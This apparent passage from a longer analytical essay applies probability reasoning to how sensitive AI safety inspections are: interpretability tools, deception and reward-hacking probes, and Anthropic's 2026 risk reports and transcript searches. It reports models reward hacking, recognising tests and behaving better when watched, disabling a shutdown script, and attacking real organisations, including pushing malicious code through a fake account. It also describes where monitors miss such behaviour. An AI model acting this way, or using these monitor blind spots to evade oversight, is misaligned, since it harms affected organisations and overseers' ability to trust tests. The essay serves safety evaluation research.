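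A dictionary also leaves part of each activation unexplained. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of this remainder, h − ĥ, with a linear function of the activation. The other half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the first, so it may be a different kind of error. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so searching again with a larger dictionary is not an independent second inspection.

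The unexplained share of activations cannot simply replace the 0.7 in the chain. A dictionary might account for 90% of the variation in activations and still lack a dangerous feature that is rare or weak, and the unexplained 10% might contain nothing of interest.

An experiment with a planted objective gives more direct evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports tests on a version of the model in the first auditing game, which had learned to exploit mistakes in reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. In an earlier Anthropic study, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training text included documents about that idea, and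 failed without those documents. But auditors of a new model do not know which documents to include.

### Reading neurons directly

Some researchers now doubt that a learned dictionary is necessary. The alternative is to read a network's neurons, the individual units whose outputs the layers combine. Researchers turned to dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that this came mostly from weak tools and fixable design problems. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

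If this is right, using neurons would nearly eliminate the problem of missing concepts. That change alone would lower the posterior in the chain above from 8.5% to about 7.8%. The neurons nobody understands could also include the most important ones.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

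### Features that stay inactive

Even a feature that is in the dictionary or corresponds to a neuron can't be found if nothing activates it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and his colleagues at the AI company Goodfire, argues that claims about how readable neurons are depend heavily on the choice of texts. It suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. Problems that matter for safety may appear in unfamiliar situations, where an explanation based on ordinary text may fail.

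Choosing inputs is harder when the model can recognise tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% in Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. A search of the model's internals on the same tests could have missed features behind that behaviour, because they may be active only when the model does not treat the situation as a test.

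Researchers also have to look at the right layer and the right token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the planted objective just before the middle of the network, but not two thirds of the way through. In another experiment they examined 50 randomly chosen tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and often missed places where the model had openly written that it might be in a test. If a sign is present at 20 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of those 20 only 18% of the time.

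### Wrong labels and missed clues

A label is a guess based on examples, and it can be wrong if the examples are only partly visible. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often active just before the word "boat", but the labelling tool used only the text before each token, so it missed the connection.

Even a correct label does not help if the auditor fails to follow it up, as happened in AuditBench. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar failure with training data. Auditors that could search only the data from the model's first stage of training did better than auditors that could search the data from every stage. The auditors with all the data mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misalignment to come from, but the revealing documents were in the first stage.

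### Probes for deception

A linear probe avoids the dictionary and the labels, since its makers choose the concept in advance. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the two approaches on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes did very well, even on prompts unlike those in training, while probes restricted to a few sparse-autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The activations therefore contained information that those features did not fully capture.

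The team had expected the opposite, because a detector built from understandable features should depend less on accidental patterns in its training data. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, though Nanda and colleagues still recommend them for finding things nobody thought to look for. When the target is clear, they prefer a purpose-built set of examples.

Some of the best-known results on deception come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained probes on the open model Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary, unrelated chat responses, the probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. If a response has a 10% probability of being deceptive before inspection, a clean result at those rates lowers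 it to between 0.1% and 0.6%.

The 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when deception is rare. Among a million responses, it produces about 10,000 false alarms. If one response is deceptive and reviewers have time to read 1,000 alarms chosen at random, they will find the deceptive one about one time in ten, even if the probe catches 95% of deceptive responses. If 100 responses are deceptive, the same reviewers will almost certainly find at least one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought probes were promising but not yet a robust defence.

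Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether anyone can measure such a detector's sensitivity yet. Researchers would need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that they do not have enough. A false statement is deceptive only if the model represents the truth and states something else in order to mislead. If researchers instruct a model to lie, its activations may mostly reflect the instruction.

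Nanda and colleagues describe a case that could easily be mislabelled as dangerous. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its maths problems, which looked like resistance to human control. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied, and they concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. If a benchmark of 100 supposedly dangerous cases contained 20 like this, a detector that caught every genuine case and ignored the confused ones would score 80%. Another detector could score well partly because it responded to confusion rather than danger.

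A benchmark can also contain only easy cases, which causes spectrum bias. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that responds to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do extremely well on examples with such thoughts but miss strategic deception that lacks them.

### Probes for reward hacking

Researchers have many more real examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50 to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three common benchmarks. The paper defines reward hacking broadly, including cases where a model copies a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

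Goodfire found a direction associated with reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers searched ordinary web text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One passage described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that cheated at drawing maps by hiding information in an image.

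According to Goodfire, probes for this signal generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases missed by AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They also need so little compute that they can be used while a model is running.

Because reward hacking is common, even a good probe leaves considerable doubt about an attempt it doesn't flag. Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. After a clean result, the chance that the attempt involved reward hacking is still 10% if half of all attempts do, and 72% if 96% do.

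### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a different way to read activations, the *natural language autoencoder*. It describes an activation in ordinary words, so it needs neither a fixed dictionary nor a label for each feature.

It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

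Nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable, and in some early experiments the text became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer to imitate summaries of text written by another model. They measure accuracy by the share of variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for:

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

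It is usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries, and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

The researchers also checked that the descriptions relate to what the model does. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's original activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time.

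#### The score on a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much these descriptions help an audit, using the same model that exploits reward models. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the objective behind that model's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time when it had the new tool but no access to the model's training data. With other tools for reading internals, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

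If these figures are sensitivities and there are no false alarms, a clean audit lowers a 10% prior to between 8.6% and 8.9%. With the older tools, the probability would stay above 9.7%. The improvement is large in relative terms, but the best figure is close to the 0.17 in the illustrative chain.

Repeated audits could do much better on this model. If each audit independently has a 15% chance of finding the objective, ten audits have an 80% chance of finding it at least once. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The calculation also does not apply to a different objective, which this tool may hardly ever reveal.

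The experiment also had an advantage that auditors of a new model would lack, because the researchers chose the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The tool helped the auditor connect the model's habits to their cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the answer began. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

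The tool also gave evidence that the model recognised tests without saying so in its writing. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In a transcript where it chose not to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion, one of the tool's descriptions included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports signs of test recognition in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

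Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of this changed as expected. The measure rose when they added a direction associated with testing to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted the direction. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. They warn that a measured 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

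The 26% figure is a reason to assume a lower sensitivity when interpreting a clean test of behaviour. The true share may be higher, because the descriptions can also miss things, as they did with the openly written suspicions.

#### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims. One description of the carrot couplet mentioned painting in a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes in the descriptions are more reliable than specific details, and that claims are more often true if they recur at neighbouring tokens. They recommend trusting recurring themes and checking important findings by other methods.

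This rule reduces false alarms but may also reduce sensitivity. In one test, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded, with support from another method, that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it instead of the tool. The brief reference to deception probably did not reflect a plan to deceive, but a real plan that was referred to only briefly would look much the same.

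The verbalizer may be unable to express some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. This method would then be unable to detect it, though other methods might. The Jacobian lens, for instance, reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers without using written descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

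### What sensitivity each position assumes

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of interpretability reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. The words "reliably" and "most" don't specify a sensitivity. A search that found 99% of the problems in 60% of categories and none in the rest would fit the description, but a clean result would lower a 10% prior probability of a problem only to 4.3%, however many times the search was repeated. If the search found 90% of problems of every kind, one clean result would lower that probability to 1.1%.

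Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, was more pessimistic the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that neither reading a model's internals nor testing its behaviour is likely to be highly reliable, but that interpretability is worth having as an extra layer of defence. In his summary of a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", if other techniques fill the gaps.

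To find a dangerous feature, an inspector must detect the concept, label it correctly and notice that it is dangerous. Combining the 0.81 detection rate with the 0.8 and 0.6 from the chain gives a sensitivity of 0.39, so a clean inspection lowers a 10% prior to 6.4%. Using 0.81 alone as the sensitivity would lower it to 2.1%.

The value of an extra layer of testing depends on whether it finds problems the other layers miss. If behavioural tests detect 80% of problems, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to 2.2%. A clean search of the network's internals then lowers it to 1.8% if the search detects 17% of the problems those tests miss, or to 1.1% if it detects half of them. Nanda and colleagues list "decorrelated evidence" among the advantages of interpretability for this reason.

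By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In a post, Nanda and colleagues recommend working on measurable tasks, such as finding a planted goal, and trying simple methods first. This approach measures sensitivity instead of assuming it. One commenter objects that much of the field no longer aims to solve misalignment. Others reply that partial methods can still greatly reduce the risk. That is true, but these methods cannot justify treating a clean result as proof of safety unless their combined sensitivity is very high.

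Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to research that should help with safety within about 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team's priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Lindsey's case for monitoring depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. As reading what a model writes detects fewer problems, even an imperfect search of its activations can catch a larger share of the problems that would otherwise be missed.

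Finding the cause of known misbehaviour requires much less. Investigators already know which transcript to examine, so they do not have to guess which inputs would activate the relevant features. If they find no explanation, they can keep looking without concluding that the model is safe.

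## Anthropic's 2026 risk assessments and transcript searches

A company deciding whether to use a new AI model has to combine audits, searches of the model's internals and experience with earlier models into one judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developers did not intend.

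Two weeks before the report came out, Anthropic disclosed that a search of its test records had found three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. The company had not noticed them when they happened, and the search had missed a fourth incident.

### The misalignment argument

The report focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report distinguishes known misalignment from misalignment that Anthropic may have missed. This unknown misalignment can be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour generally, or context-dependent, appearing only in certain situations. The table gives the first six of the report's eight main claims.

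| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
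| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |

The other two are that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Claim 3 is an inference from a clean result, since Anthropic has looked for severe pervasive misalignment and not found it. The strength of that inference depends on Claim 1. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan and do harm without leaving noticeable signs, so an inspection would have low sensitivity. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for an earlier model, examines related abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing the steps down.

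Suppose Anthropic's inspections have a 90% chance of detecting severe misalignment in a model without strong covert capabilities and a 10% chance in a model with them. The table shows how their overall sensitivity depends on the chance that a misaligned model would have such capabilities.

| Chance of strong covert capabilities | Sensitivity | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 1.2% |
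| 10% | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 8.4% |

Tests of covert capabilities are also inspections, and a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on them. Claim 1 would then look well supported even though it was false.

### From "unlikely" to "very unlikely"

Anthropic bases Claim 3 on four narrower claims. The first is that experience with its earlier models makes unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This evidence has the same weakness as a software developer's record with earlier products, because if Anthropic's inspections cannot detect some kind of misalignment, earlier models that had it would also seem sound.

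Anthropic calls such misalignment "somewhat unlikely", based on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published two weeks after the risk report, describes a similar experiment. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's publicly available models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

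The deliberately misaligned model is a planted case, and its detection shows that the simulations can expose very bad behaviour. But one detection in one trial gives a 95% lower bound on sensitivity of only 5%, and a model with subtler faults would be harder to catch.

The third claim is that the specific training of the new models is somewhat unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Any later inspection that relies on reading that reasoning could then be less likely to detect problems.

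The fourth claim rests on the alignment assessment, which Anthropic says makes unknown severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely". None of the four claims is stronger than "unlikely", but several pieces of moderate evidence can justify "very unlikely" if they are sufficiently independent. Suppose experience with earlier models gives a 10% probability of such misalignment, the evidence about training halves the odds, and a clean alignment assessment with a sensitivity of 0.7 multiplies them by 0.3. The probability then falls to 1.6%.

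If one fifth of possible misalignment would escape both the checks on training and the assessment, but the average sensitivity of each is unchanged, the probability is 2.6%. Further evidence with the same blind spot could not lower it below 2.2%. Strong covert capabilities would create such a blind spot and could also help a model evade the safeguards in Claim 6.

### Limitations and the change of rating

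Anthropic lists four limitations of the argument:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.
- They may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

A sudden change would make earlier models a poor guide to the prior probability of misalignment. The other three limitations mean that Anthropic's inspections may be less sensitive than the company assumes.

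Anthropic accepts that the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low", so the choice between the two ratings was close. When a clean result is borderline and the inspection's sensitivity is in doubt, the higher rating is easier to defend, even if nobody has found a new dangerous tendency.

### METR's reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers an earlier report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR had access to an unredacted version of the report and other materials. It found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places.

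Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sums up their review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can find errors in the reasoning, but they have little chance of discovering an incident that the company has missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, which weakens a favourable review as evidence because readers might never see an unfavourable one. In this case, METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none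 of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its November review of a different risk, that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

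### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. A clean result is then weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on what the model does differently.

Suppose a misaligned model suspects a test in 95% of runs and does something harmful in 1% of the others, and testers carry out 500 independent runs.

| Effect of suspicion on harmful behaviour | Chance that 500 runs reveal it | Posterior from a 10% prior |
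|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 0.07% |
| Halves it | 93% | 0.8% |
| Stops it | 22% | 8.0% |

If suspicion stops the harmful behaviour, only about 25 of the 500 runs can reveal it. Testers could compensate with 20 times as many runs, unless the model recognises every run of that test. The model would then be hiding the behaviour as effectively as a government that clears a site before every inspection.

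A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its environment is simulated. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better in real use, but Mythos 5 had repeatedly called its environment a simulation while attacking real systems.

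Researchers can test how much a model's beliefs affect its actions by rerunning a transcript from a chosen point with the evidence changed. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

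Researchers can also alter a model's activations, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or look for unspoken suspicion with natural language autoencoders.

Even a large improvement in test results can be hard to interpret. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 through hacking exercises with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one, it used a fake account to press a software developer to accept malicious code.

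Newer models did much less of this in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, but that AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. A model that had only got better at recognising tests could show the same improvement.

### The search of 141,006 runs

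Anthropic's transcript searches began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Reviewers identified three incidents, involving six runs, within a day of starting.

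In each incident, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

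Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. If it had sampled 1% of runs at random, it would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of these six.

The three incidents could not show how sensitive the new search was, because the search itself had found them. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents.

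Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company discovered this set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained another incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. A more careful reading of the transcripts already collected would not have found this incident, because its transcript was not among them.

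### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

The search found all four known incidents, which is evidence that it works, but four is a small sample. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 47%. If every sensitivity from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the mean estimate of sensitivity after this result is 5/6, or about 83%.

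Both figures assume that the incidents are independent and typical of those the search might miss. All four came from hacking exercises built by one outside company, Irregular, and all had the same basic cause. If they count as only one independent case, the lower bound drops to 5%. The table shows how the clean result would affect the probability of one further serious incident among the transcripts.

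| Sensitivity | Posterior from a 10% prior | Posterior from a 30% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| 47% | 5.5% | 18% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 29% |

Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so it could look for the kinds of traces they had left and would have known that something was wrong if the search had missed one. It could do neither for an incident that nobody knew about. A fairer test would use planted transcripts of varied incidents, written by people who did not design the search. If the search found all 60 planted transcripts, its miss rate for incidents like those would be at most 5%, with 95% confidence.

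The two-visit calculation for frog ponds requires independent searches, so it can't reliably show here whether any incidents were missed. The first search found three incidents, and the second found those three and one more, which gives an estimated total of four and none still missing. But the second search was designed with knowledge of the first one's results, and both may be good at finding the same obvious incidents.

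The search can find an unknown incident only if the first scan flags its transcript and Claude then recognises what happened. Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that the first scan did not flag. Checking a random sample of those would do little to rule out rare incidents. Even if a sample of one million contained none, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 1,400 among the roughly 472 million.

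The review can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The review of the 9.2 million transcripts found this incident, but similar reasoning in another transcript might have caused it to miss one.

The clean result also applies only to the transcripts Anthropic searched. XenoSpectrum reports that the company rates the incident in AISI's July tests as comparable in seriousness to the earlier Mythos 5 incident, so Anthropic would presumably have reported it if the search had included AISI's transcripts.

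### One missed problem as evidence of others

When an inspection turns out to have missed a problem, people should lower their estimate of its sensitivity and so raise their estimate of how many other problems it has missed. The 2026 risk report contains an example. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop models helping anyone build biological weapons had not covered a set of conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and its disclosure retroactively worsened a rating of chemical and biological risk.

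Suppose a company checks its safeguards every month. An observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the checks are good, meaning they have a 50% chance of finding any gap each month, and a 10% chance that they are poor, meaning they have only a 10% chance of finding it. The probability that a gap goes unnoticed for eleven months is 0.05% if the checks are good and 31% if they are poor. If the observer learns that a gap did go unnoticed for that long, the probability that the checks are poor rises from 10% to about 99%.

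If a second gap had a 10% prior probability of existing throughout the same period, the probability that it exists unnoticed rises from 0.4% to 3.3%, even though nobody has learned anything about it directly. Even after the company closes the first gap, the observer should expect more undiscovered gaps than before.

The increase is smaller if the cause of the miss is unlikely to affect other problems. If one testing company had a faulty internet setting, its other tests may have the same fault, but that is little evidence about whether models sabotage ordinary programming work. If the company finds the cause and searches everywhere for it, a clean result can also lower the estimate again.

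The failure of Anthropic's pre-release audits has wider implications than the faulty setting. Anthropic acknowledges that the audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. It had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The company has since added such a test but thinks other gaps probably remain.

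These audits are part of the evidence for Claim 3, but Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence against Claim 3, which concerns pervasive misalignment, than against Claim 4, which depends on how much harm a model could do in untested situations.
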